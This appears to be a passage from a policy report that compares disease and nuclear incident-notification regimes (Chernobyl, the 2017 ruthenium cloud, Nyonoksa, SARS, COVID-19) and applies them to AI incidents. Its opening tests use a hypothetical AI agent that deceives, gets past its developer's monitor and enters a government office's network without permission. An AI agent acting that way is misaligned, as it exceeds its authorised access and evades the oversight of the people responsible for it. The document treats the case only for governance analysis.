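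**IHR-style test.** The impact isn't serious, and the official in state A doesn't expect other countries to ban the company's products. But the intrusion is unusual, and other copies of the agent could get into networks elsewhere. Two answers are yes, so state A must report. If the official decides that the risk of spread is no longer significant because the company has repaired its monitor, only one answer is yes and state A can stay silent. Health officials disagreed most on the question about spread.

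**National security test.** In September 2026, the United States proposed to China a notification mechanism for AI incidents "that could affect national security". That wording comes from an Associated Press report reproduced in Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) summarizes the same report with "threaten" instead of "affect", which would be a higher threshold. Neither phrase is treaty language. State A can say that the incident doesn't meet the test because the office was about to publish the tables anyway, but State B would probably regard any break-in at a government office as a security matter.

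| Test | Triggers? | Judgement that reverses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73-style | No | Exposure of the survey answers breaches a rights obligation |
| SB 53-style | No | The deception shows increased catastrophic risk |
| IHR-style | Yes, narrowly | The risk of spread is not significant |
| National security | No | Any intrusion into a government site is a security matter |

Only the IHR-style test triggers a report, and it does so by the smallest possible margin. The other three would require a debatable judgement in favour of reporting from the company or government, which may prefer silence. The national security test seems the easiest to avoid because, unlike the first two tests, it doesn't specify which facts matter, so an official can deny that there was a threat to national security without saying what would have counted as one.

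### Honest disagreement and deliberate avoidance

Scenario tests record only answers, so they cannot show whether an official answered sincerely or evasively. For each of the four events that the health experts considered not notifiable, between 42 and 60 percent of officials agreed with them. A government that stayed silent about such an event could point to dozens of countries whose officials had made the same choice when nothing was at stake, and its excuse would be hard to refute.

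The results may also make officials look more forthcoming than they are. Haustein and colleagues note that an unnecessary notification may seem more acceptable than a missed one, and that the answers show only what officials think a country should notify. They also cite a WHO audit which found that, in practice, contact points were not yet a major source of early information. Since these offices recognised most notifiable events in the scenarios, the researchers suspect causes other than Annex 2, such as weak surveillance, information that doesn't reach the right office, or politics.

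Asking officials about their real decisions doesn't settle the matter either. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5 percent of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify the WHO of a potential emergency. One reason was that the outbreak was local and could not spread abroad. Another was "maybe fear of its impact". The first reason may be a correct reading of Annex 2, or it may be a more acceptable way to express the same fear.

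Researchers could detect some self-interest with a different design, telling half of the officials that an event happened in their own country and the other half that it happened in a neighbouring one. If the first group found the same event less serious, self-interest would be a likely reason. This would still measure only an average bias. Explaining why a particular government stayed silent would take internal evidence, such as messages or an employee's testimony. SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law, including by failing to report such an incident.

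### Lists of events that states always notify

The IHR avoid much of this uncertainty for four diseases by making a single case of any of them notifiable. The third criterion of Gomez and colleagues does the same for AI. They justify it for events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the event and its consequences. Under a similar idea from Chatham House, a British research institute, breaching a pre-agreed red line would activate protocols such as threat reporting in AI-enabled biological weapons design.

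Lists are also easy to copy into domestic rules. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* covers 47 American jurisdictions in 2009. More than 90 percent of them required reports of the four listed diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis, while 25 percent used the WHO's algorithm for risk assessments. This matters for AI because a company usually has to make the first report.

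But a list leaves out whatever its drafters didn't foresee. Until June 2007, states had to notify the WHO automatically only of cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*. SARS, a new disease, was not on that list. A list of AI incidents would probably go out of date faster than a list of diseases.

People can also argue about whether an event matches an entry. In the statistics case, the company could argue that it never lost control of its agent, because it could have switched the agent off at any time. Even a precise entry doesn't guarantee compliance. One of the ten health events was a case of wild-type polio, which the IHR list by name, and at least 9 percent of officials still did not say that a country should notify it.

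A more exact entry for AI might cover any case in which an agent enters a non-public part of another organisation's system without permission. A company can check this in its logs, and the intrusion in state B would clearly qualify. But the entry would also cover every agent that guesses a web address and reaches a page left unprotected by mistake.

Too many such cases could bury the important ones. In the test by Edelstein and colleagues, about a quarter of the events were of international concern, yet almost two thirds of those that Annex 2 flagged were false alarms. If only one AI incident in 100 mattered abroad, a rule with the same accuracy would produce about 620 notifications for every 1,000 incidents, and only about ten would matter. Edelstein and colleagues accept false alarms in order to miss very little, as long as the volume stays low. Nobody knows what the volume would be for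 AI, but it has been low in health. According to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*, the WHO's secure site showed just 24 events reported by the United States by the end of 2011.

These false alarms come from Annex 2's broad questions, not from its list. Over-reporting is therefore a good argument against a long or loosely worded list, but a weak one against a short list of rare events that a developer can confirm from its own records. Theft of model weights is a strong candidate for such a list, while stray connections by agents are better left to a broader test. A short list may also lower the reporting penalty, because if a state must report every theft of weights, reporting one does not imply that the state considers it especially dangerous.

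## Nuclear accidents: Chernobyl and the record since 1986

Nuclear accidents show what governments do when they have a great deal to lose, unlike surveys in which officials judge invented events and risk nothing by answering honestly. Chernobyl is the best-documented case, because some of the Soviet leaders' papers later became public.

### Three days in April 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday, 26 April 1986. The first reports to reach Moscow were wrong. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, shows that the station's director reported that the fire was out and the reactor was undamaged. The energy ministry then told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, that there was no need to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat.

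The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later wrote that the leadership did not realise until that evening that the reactor had exploded. If so, ignorance explains the first day of silence but not the next two. On 27 April the authorities evacuated Pripyat, and the radioactive cloud reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, on its way to the Baltic Sea. The government knew this by 28 April at the latest, because the prime minister mentioned it at a Politburo meeting.

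The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), the record of that meeting, shows broad support for making a statement. Gorbachev said that "we must not delay" one. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. But the leaders were thinking mainly of their own public. Gorbachev wanted to inform Soviet citizens first, and Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. Gromyko also suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet nuclear equipment. In the published record, nobody proposed warning the countries downwind, and the only decision about information was to prepare an announcement for the press.

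On the same day, according to a study of past disasters in The Option Space, an AI governance newsletter, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*, a less authoritative account, describes what followed. The Swedes ruled out their own plant as the source, and the wind direction led them to suspect Chernobyl. Their diplomatic enquiries were unsuccessful until they threatened to submit an official request to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a brief announcement.

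Soviet leaders had probably decided to announce the accident before they heard about the detection at Forsmark in Sweden, though Swedish pressure may have determined when they did so. Sweden does not appear in the Politburo record, and Dobrynin spoke of foreign detection as something still to come. His remark at least shows that the leaders were considering the chance of detection, as the models would predict. Even so, the cloud had been spreading for more than two days by the time they announced the accident.

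### What stayed secret

The announcement revealed the accident but not how serious it was. According to Vorotnikov's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986), the leaders heard the next morning that the situation was "catastrophic", with the reactor practically destroyed and the radiation level extremely high. In public they claimed to have the situation under control.

Secret protocols of the Politburo's Chernobyl group put the number of people in hospital at 3,454 on 6 May and 10,198 on 12 May. About 350 of them had radiation sickness on each date. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted level of exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who obtained the protocols in 1991, believes the new limits explain why hospitals then began discharging patients in large numbers.

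On 14 May Gorbachev told television viewers that the government had released details as quickly as it learned them. *Gorbachev Says the 'Worst Is Over,' Blasts West 'Lies'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he also complained about exaggerated Western reports of thousands of deaths. Soviet secrecy had made such reports hard to refute. American intelligence analysts called the official figure of two deaths "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day. A government that has hidden an accident may find that nobody believes it even when it tells the truth, and this concealment penalty arises without any treaty.

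The Soviet Union became more open over the summer, but within limits. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) found that the Politburo knew by July that the reactor's design was partly to blame for the explosion. At the end of August, Soviet experts presented a large amount of technical information at a meeting in Vienna. According to the IAEA's record of its September conference, a delegate acknowledged this but said the earlier delay had created difficulties for governments trying to protect their populations.

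### Why the Soviet Union accepted a duty to notify

Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning in his speech of 14 May. A week later the IAEA's board decided to convene a group of experts. Representatives of 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and drafted the Convention, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The conference adopted it in September, and the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately.

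The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA, which already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts both blocs trusted, and staff who could draft treaties. These advantages explain how states could agree so quickly, but not why the Soviet Union wanted an agreement.

States may have accepted the Convention because detection abroad had already made it futile to hide a large release. A state gives up little by promising to tell its neighbours what they will find out within days. Consistent with this, the Convention leaves out near misses, which foreign instruments could never pick up. But readings at Forsmark had revealed only that an accident had happened, and the Soviet Union still managed to keep its hospital figures secret for years. Detection also doesn't explain why the duty to notify leaves out weapons, since fallout from a damaged warhead could drift across a border too.

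Another possible reason is that the treaty put little burden on states, since it left them wide discretion and carried no penalty. Gorbachev was facing wide criticism for withholding the news for nearly three days, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and could repair some of the damage by proposing a warning system. In September most countries with nuclear power plants said they would observe the Convention even before it took effect, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), which suggests that they did not expect it to harm them.

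The treaty did place some burden on states, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl's Legacy* reported during the negotiations that the emerging consensus covered military production reactors and the reactors of warships and submarines. Navies would much rather keep submarine accidents secret. Gorbachev may also have been partly sincere. Notes from a Politburo session show him insisting on informing the West as well as the socialist countries, which used the same reactors.

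Both explanations are plausible, and the events of 1986 alone don't show which mattered more. The two explanations lead to different expectations about later accidents. If detection mattered more, we would expect states to promptly notify others of anything that foreign instruments can measure. If the light burden on states mattered more, we would expect them to use the discretion the treaty allows, or stay silent, whenever notifying becomes awkward.

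### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan was required to give notice as soon as a significant release across its borders became likely, and it contacted the IAEA on the first day. Television stations were showing the damaged plant live, so the case is weak evidence of what Japan would have done if it could have kept the accident secret.

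In April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it, but the Convention left Japan to judge whether the water was dangerous enough to require a warning.

The accident did not lead states to close this gap. The Option Space notes that the accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan.

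### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reports that laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway found the same isotope later that day. The levels were harmless, but the size of the cloud suggested a large release. By 6 October the French radiation protection institute, IRSN, had calculated that the ruthenium probably came from the southern Urals in Russia or somewhere nearby (*Detection of ruthenium-106 in the air*, 2017).

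The next day the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 36 countries sent measurements, and that all of them denied any event on their territory that could explain the cloud. The IAEA's list included only two readings from Russia, one showing no ruthenium and the other very little.

Russia's weather service had much more striking figures. Samples from late September at two posts near Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel, contained 986 and 440 times the previous month's level. The service drew attention to these figures on 21 November. It denied having hidden them, saying it had put its data online on 13 October. Even if it had, anyone who relied on the IAEA's list would have missed the most important readings.

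Masson and colleagues collected more than 1,100 air measurements and worked out what could have produced them:

- Stations across Romania detected the cloud almost simultaneously, so it had travelled far enough to spread over some 600 kilometres.
- Mountain stations measured less ruthenium than nearby stations at lower altitudes, which ruled out a satellite burning up in the atmosphere.
- The ruthenium arrived without the other products of nuclear fission, which ruled out a reactor accident and pointed to reprocessing.

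They concluded that the release came from the southern Urals and that Mayak was a possible source. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) found that ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Because Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel, they considered it the most likely source.

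Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident. A Russian institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 but could not agree on a source. The European regulators also asked about taking measurements on site but did not get a positive answer, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

If Mayak was the source, Russia may not have owed a notification. The Convention covers reprocessing plants and the cloud crossed many borders, but Russia could have argued that such low levels of radioactivity had no safety significance for other states. To make that argument, it would have had to admit the release. Russia instead denied that anything had happened, and the IAEA said it could not identify the place of origin "without factual reporting from a State".

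A government can also deny a release in good faith, because the release may come from a plant that no nuclear regulator monitors. In 1998 a steelworks near Algeciras in Spain accidentally melted a source of radioactive caesium, and several European countries detected the caesium. This explanation is less convincing for the 2017 release, because Hopp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a private facility routinely handling so much ruthenium.

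### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russian officials said the explosion happened during a rocket test involving "isotope power sources", according to The Barents Observer's *Russia's Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion*. American experts suspected a cruise missile with a nuclear engine.

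The official description matters because the Convention covers all reactors but only some uses of radioisotopes. If the missile carried an isotope battery rather than a reactor, Russia could argue that notification was voluntary. A late-August entry in a log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) lists fission isotopes that indicated a reactor accident. Even if a reactor was involved, such a brief local rise in radiation may not have met the Convention's threshold.

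Other countries learned of the explosion partly from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), whose worldwide monitoring network detected it at four stations. To find out what had exploded, analysts also needed data from stations that collect radioactive particles, which are operated by their host countries. Starting two days after the explosion, some of the Russian stations stopped sending data. Arms Control Today's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* reports that only two of seven were sending data by 13 August, and that two more had resumed by 20 August.

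Russian officials first blamed "communication and network issues". Then the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. He had a legal argument, since the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. But Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that Russia had joined the data-sharing system and that the stations normally transmit automatically.

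An anonymous source in the nuclear industry suggested that the purpose was to hide which isotopes the accident had released, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019). One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the switch from citing a network fault to claiming a right to withhold data makes an innocent fault harder to believe.

### Detection without attribution

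Other countries can discover a nuclear accident themselves by detecting radioactivity, but they can't always determine from it who was responsible or what went wrong.

| Accident | How outsiders could learn of it | Could they locate it? | Could they establish the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Radiation alarm in Sweden | Roughly, from the wind | Only with Soviet information |
| Fukushima | Live television | Yes | Mostly from Japanese information |
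| Ruthenium-106 | Air filters across Europe | The region, but not with certainty the site | In part, from the isotopes |
| Nyonoksa | Four CTBTO stations | Yes | In part; the Russian stations closest to the explosion stopped sending data |

The distinction between detecting a release and proving its source changes the calculation in the notification model. With the earlier numbers, a state loses 8 points by notifying and 15 if others catch it concealing. If neighbours are certain to detect a release but have only an even chance of proving where it came from, a state that conceals loses 7.5 points on average, so it stays silent even though its neighbours know about the release. Penalties based on suspicion could make notifying the better choice, but they are hard to target when dozens of governments have issued the same denial.

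States' later conduct gives some support to both explanations of the treaty. Japan gave notice of an accident that everyone could see, but no state came forward after the ruthenium release. States seem to notify reliably when others can prove what happened, and in those cases the treaty may add little beyond a faster and more orderly exchange of information.

AI incidents are less certain to be detected than radioactive releases, and a developer can withhold its logs much as Russia withheld its monitoring data. Security teams in different countries could partly remedy this by comparing traces of unexplained intrusions without waiting for their governments, as the Ring of Five laboratories compared air filters. They might establish that the same agent had entered several networks, but they would probably still need the developer's logs to prove whose agent it was.

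### How much the record can prove

Serious nuclear accidents are rare, so one unusual case can distort conclusions about how states behave. The two disputed cases after 1986 both point to Russia, which makes it hard to tell whether they reflect a weakness of the Convention or the habits of one government. Routine notifications of minor events attract much less attention than a suspected cover-up, so the famous cases may make states look more secretive than they are.

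Successful concealment distorts the record in the opposite direction. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak and contaminated a strip of land more than 100 kilometres long. The Soviet authorities evacuated over 10,000 people but did not publicly admit the accident for about three decades. Today's monitoring networks would make a release of that size harder to hide, but a smaller accident that sent nothing measurable across a border could still go unreported, and it would not appear in any study of how states behave.

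## Disease outbreaks: SARS, COVID-19 and what reporting cost

Instruments abroad detect radioactive fallout within days, but other countries may not notice a new disease for weeks, because the travellers who carry it have symptoms that look like influenza. In this respect, outbreaks resemble AI incidents more closely than nuclear accidents do. A government that learns of an outbreak early can choose whether to tell others, and it often has to decide before its own doctors have identified the disease.

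### SARS, 2002–2003

The first known case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. GPHIN, a Canadian system that scans news feeds for signs of disease, picked up some of the earliest hints of the outbreak. On 10 February 2003, the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. China's health ministry sent its first report the next day, 87 days after the first case. It gave a total of 305 cases and five deaths.

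Three days later, the ministry said the outbreak was coming under control, according to WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003). This was roughly right for Guangdong, where the epidemic had peaked in the first week of February. But on 21 February a doctor who had treated patients there checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill. He infected at least 12 other people on his floor, and the infections spread from the hotel to hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

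Staff in those hospitals treated their first patients without protection because they didn't know a new disease existed. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a travel advisory three days later. After that, every country with imported cases prevented further spread or kept it very low, except in some Chinese provinces, according to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003). An equally clear warning in January might have spared the first four cities too.

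China's figures were also too low. On 26 March it raised Guangdong's total to 792 cases and 31 deaths. The increase overstates the earlier undercount, because the old figure stopped at 9 February and the new one at 28 February, and some of the added patients fell ill between those dates.

The undercount in Beijing is harder to excuse. In early April the health minister said the whole city had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, then wrote to the media that a single military hospital had 60. On 15 April a WHO team received permission to visit military hospitals, and the next day it estimated that Beijing might have as many as 200 cases, when the official count was 37. On 20 April the government announced 339 previously undisclosed cases and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor.

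A month later WHO warned that concealing an outbreak carries "a very high price". It listed lost credibility, growing economic damage at home, harm to neighbouring countries and the risk that the outbreak gets out of control. Only lost credibility is clearly a concealment penalty as the models define it. The risk of an uncontrolled outbreak comes mainly from going without help, and a government faces it even if nobody discovers the concealment.

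Canada's openness didn't protect Toronto from the WHO's travel advice either. On 23 April the WHO advised travellers to postpone inessential trips to Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto. Canada had reported its cases promptly in March, while Beijing had just admitted to hundreds of undisclosed patients. The advice lasted a week for Toronto and about two months for Beijing, but the difference probably reflected the course of the epidemics more than the governments' honesty.

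### What the 2005 rules were meant to repair

China did not break the IHR by staying silent in the winter of 2002–03, because SARS was not one of the three diseases that states then had to report. Governments were already revising the rules, and SARS made the work urgent. Unlike the earlier rules, the 2005 version covers any disease and lets the WHO question a government about an email like the one of 10 February.

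Under these rules, China would almost certainly have had to notify the WHO before February, because an unexplained pneumonia that was infecting hospital staff was serious and unusual. But the rules would not have given WHO experts access to Beijing's military hospitals, because visits still require the government's consent.

### COVID-19, from December 2019 to 30 January 2020

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, is the fullest official reconstruction of the COVID-19 outbreak. The World Health Assembly requested the review. The Panel aimed to understand events without assigning blame, so the lack of accusations in its report doesn't clear anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) presents the Associated Press's findings, which drew on internal documents and recordings of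 WHO meetings. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December | Doctors in Wuhan send a pneumonia patient's sample to a private laboratory |
| 27 December | Vision Medicals, a laboratory company, has pieced together most of a new virus's genome; it alerts Wuhan officials |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
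| 31 December | The press reports one of the notices; the commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases; the WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 1 January | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | The WHO formally requests verification; China briefs it on 44 cases |
| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
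| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan; the WHO's emergency committee ends its first meeting divided |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |

The WHO heard of the outbreak on 31 December in three ways. Taiwan's disease-control agency wrote to ask about press reports. A machine translation of a Chinese news article appeared on ProMED, an online alert service, and reached WHO headquarters. The WHO's office in China noticed the Wuhan bulletin. None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, although some later accounts, such as *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries*, state that the Chinese authorities informed the WHO that day.

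The 2005 rules then worked more or less as intended. China answered the formal request for verification on the day it arrived, and the WHO passed the news on within two days. But WHO officials complained privately that China was stalling on details they needed, even though it was technically meeting its legal obligations. A state can meet its duty to notify without giving others the information they need most.

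The clearest case is the genome, which other countries needed to identify the virus reliably. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January, and two other government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had done so by 5 January. But China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang published the genome anyway on 11 January, and the official laboratories followed the next day. Before the genome was published, scientists in Bangkok had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan and had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

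Lili Ren, a virologist at a state-affiliated institute in Beijing, had already uploaded a nearly complete genome of the virus to GenBank, a US government database, on 28 December, but GenBank did not publish it. Jesse Bloom, a virus expert in Seattle, told The San Juan Daily Star that the sequence would have strongly suggested a new coronavirus to anyone who looked at it then. The Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* treats the upload as a reason to ask what China knew and when. The question is fair, but a government trying to hide a virus would be unlikely to upload its genome to a US database. More likely, Ren followed normal scientific practice before anyone told her not to.

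China also took at least two more weeks to give the WHO detailed data on patients. Gauden Galea, the WHO's top official in China, complained in a meeting that his office received information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. The WHO publicly praised China's openness, most likely to coax it into sharing more. An organisation that depends on a government's goodwill for information cannot easily punish that government for withholding some of it.

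Some of the delay had causes other than China's notification. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before the WHO declared one. The declaration was the strongest warning available to the WHO, but most governments chose to wait and see. They did little until March, and the Panel called February "a lost month".

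### What is still in dispute

Nobody has established how large the outbreak was when China first briefed the WHO, or how much officials knew about its size. Chinese researchers later identified 174 people in Wuhan whose symptoms had begun in 2019, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). That is 130 more than China reported on 3 January, but officials did not necessarily hide those patients. Doctors had diagnosed 74 of the 174 without a laboratory test. The first definition of a suspected case, even if applied honestly, would also have missed mild infections, because it required pneumonia with fever, visible changes in the lungs and an abnormal white cell count. Patients also had to have either failed to improve on antibiotics or had a link to Wuhan's Huanan seafood market or a similar patient.

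The Independent Panel found that the evidence of transmission between people was also not definitive in December, though by the end of the month there were signs that it was likely. A woman who had visited the market had a chest scan similar to those of her husband and son, who had not. In January, Wuhan's health commission nevertheless reported no evidence that the virus spread from person to person. This may have been defensible as a statement about proof, but it encouraged people to assume they were safe. The Panel thinks the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people until they knew otherwise.

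The origin of the COVID-19 virus remains unknown. The WHO's advisory group considers a jump from animals to humans the best-supported explanation but can't rule out a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. The group also asked Germany and the United States for information, and it has not received everything it needs from governments.

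By Milgrom's argument, outsiders should assume the worst about records that a government has and won't show. Many people have done so in this case, but the advisory group did not. It had good reason, because a government that regards the inquiry as hostile may withhold even records that would clear it.

### Information held back inside a state

A duty to notify falls on the national government, which can pass on only what it knows. In January 2003, experts in Guangdong sent the provincial health bureau a top-secret report on the new pneumonia. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, nobody authorized to open it was available for three days, and Beijing learned of the disease that month. Malani and Laxminarayan instead say that Guangdong first reported to the national ministry in November 2002. If they are right, Beijing was responsible for most of the delay before February, but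 if Huang is right, the province caused much of it.

Wuhan's officials had a political reason to stay silent in January 2020 because they were preparing for two important annual meetings. Almendron's *Wuhan officials tried to cover up covid-19* describes how the National Health Commission sent three teams of experts to the city between 31 December and 20 January. Local obstruction made it hard for the first two teams to find evidence that the virus was contagious. The authorities also punished doctors who had shared information, including the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang, which discouraged others from speaking.

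American intelligence agencies also concluded that officials in Wuhan had kept Beijing uninformed for weeks, according to CNN's *US intel agencies find Wuhan officials kept Beijing in the dark* (2020). This finding is more credible because it was inconvenient for the Trump administration, which was blaming the Communist Party's leadership, as the NZ Herald points out. But it comes from anonymous officials describing secret material.

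The central government also concealed information. The National Health Commission ordered that the genome be kept secret, and on 6 January health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. CNN's sources also said that the party's leaders obscured what they knew once they learned of the virus. Local officials could have misled Beijing and Beijing could still have concealed what it knew, if it knew in early January that the virus was new but not how easily it spread.

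Dali Yang's *Wuhan* (2024) attributes much of the weak early response to COVID-19 to fragmented authority, which outsiders tend to overlook because the Chinese state appears centralized. China's disease-control agency, for example, raised its internal emergency level in early January 2020 but had no power to warn the public.

Similar problems occur below the level of city government. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) describes how Indonesian poultry farmers avoided telling officials about dead birds during the bird flu outbreaks of 2006–07. They expected officials to kill their flocks and pay too little for them, and they feared the anger of neighbours whose birds would also be killed. Local politicians were reluctant to upset the poultry industry.

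Governments can reduce this reporting penalty by paying for the loss. Compensation for slaughtered animals has usually been 75 to 90 percent of their market value. Farmers hide their animals if it is too low, and bring in more from elsewhere to collect the money if it is too high. The IHR provide no such payment to a country that loses trade because it reported an outbreak.

Wuhan's officials were in much the same position as an AI developer, because they knew about the problem first and had their own reasons to stay silent. China's central government had trouble getting the facts from them even though it could dismiss or imprison them, which is more power than most governments have over a technology company.

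### Countries that reported quickly

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan estimate that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. Mexico and South Africa later reported under the revised International Health Regulations, which were supposed to restrain such reactions.

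| | Mexico, 2009 | South Africa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| What it found | A new strain of H1N1 influenza | The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus |
| First notice to the WHO | 12 April, of an unexplained respiratory outbreak | 24 November |
| Public announcement | 23 April | 25 November |
| First foreign measures | Russia and China banned pork by 27 April; Cuba and Argentina suspended flights on 28 April | Britain announced a ban on flights from six countries the same day |
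| Measures that followed | China suspended flights on 2 May and quarantined more than 70 Mexicans, most of them healthy | EU countries, the United States and Canada announced travel bans on 26 November |

The WHO advised against travel restrictions in both cases. It also said that people could not catch the influenza from properly cooked pork. The health economists Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith later estimated that Mexico lost about $2.8 billion in tourism over five months. Only part of this was a reporting penalty, meaning a loss that Mexico could have avoided by saying nothing. Mexico closed schools and restaurants itself, and many tourists would have stayed away however they had heard of the epidemic.

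That part may have been small. American laboratories had found the same virus in two Californian children by mid-April, so Mexico's outbreak would probably have come to light within weeks anyway. The United States faced pork bans too, but China and Argentina did not suspend flights from American cities. This fits Ge's model, in which other countries treat a well-connected state more gently, although Mexico was also reporting many more severe cases.

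South Africa found Omicron because it had an unusually good network for sequencing the virus. It notified the WHO 15 days after doctors had taken the first known sample. Britain's flight ban took effect at noon on the day after South Africa publicly announced the variant. The American ban covered eight countries, only two of which had confirmed a case. Dutch scientists soon discovered Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa warned anyone. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants.

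Malani and Laxminarayan's model predicts this kind of reaction to a country with good tests. Still, South Africa had little to gain from silence, since laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were also putting Omicron sequences in a public database. As with nuclear accidents, the best-known cases of prompt notification are ones in which others were about to find out.

The IHR's limits on travel bans did little to restrain governments in 2020. By 23 March, 174 countries and territories had imposed COVID-19 travel restrictions, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether closing borders indiscriminately broke the rules or was a necessary precaution. A government deciding whether to report a new disease today has to expect travel bans within days, whether or not they are legal.

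### Telling concealment from honest uncertainty

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes between a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak and its willingness to tell other countries. A state that lacks either may notify late, and the date of notification alone doesn't show which was lacking.

In 2004, Vietnam declared an outbreak of bird flu on 8 January, Laos on 14 January, Thailand and Cambodia on 23 January and Indonesia on 25 January. The National Research Council considers it highly unlikely that the disease reached all five countries so close together, and Indonesia had unofficially detected it the previous August. The Council blames the delays in reporting partly on poor laboratories and a lack of skilled staff, and partly on pressure to protect poultry sales and tourism.

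The clustering fits both explanations. After Vietnam declared its outbreak, importers would suspect its neighbours anyway, so those countries had less to lose by reporting. But vets elsewhere also learned from Vietnam's announcement what to look for.

The name a government gives a disease can suggest that it is hiding an outbreak. Officials in India reported cholera as gastroenteritis, and several Caribbean countries described dengue as a "viral fever" to protect tourism. Thailand first reported its bird flu as avian cholera. A vague name may be the best description before test results arrive, but a government that keeps using it afterwards is probably trying to avoid a reporting threshold.

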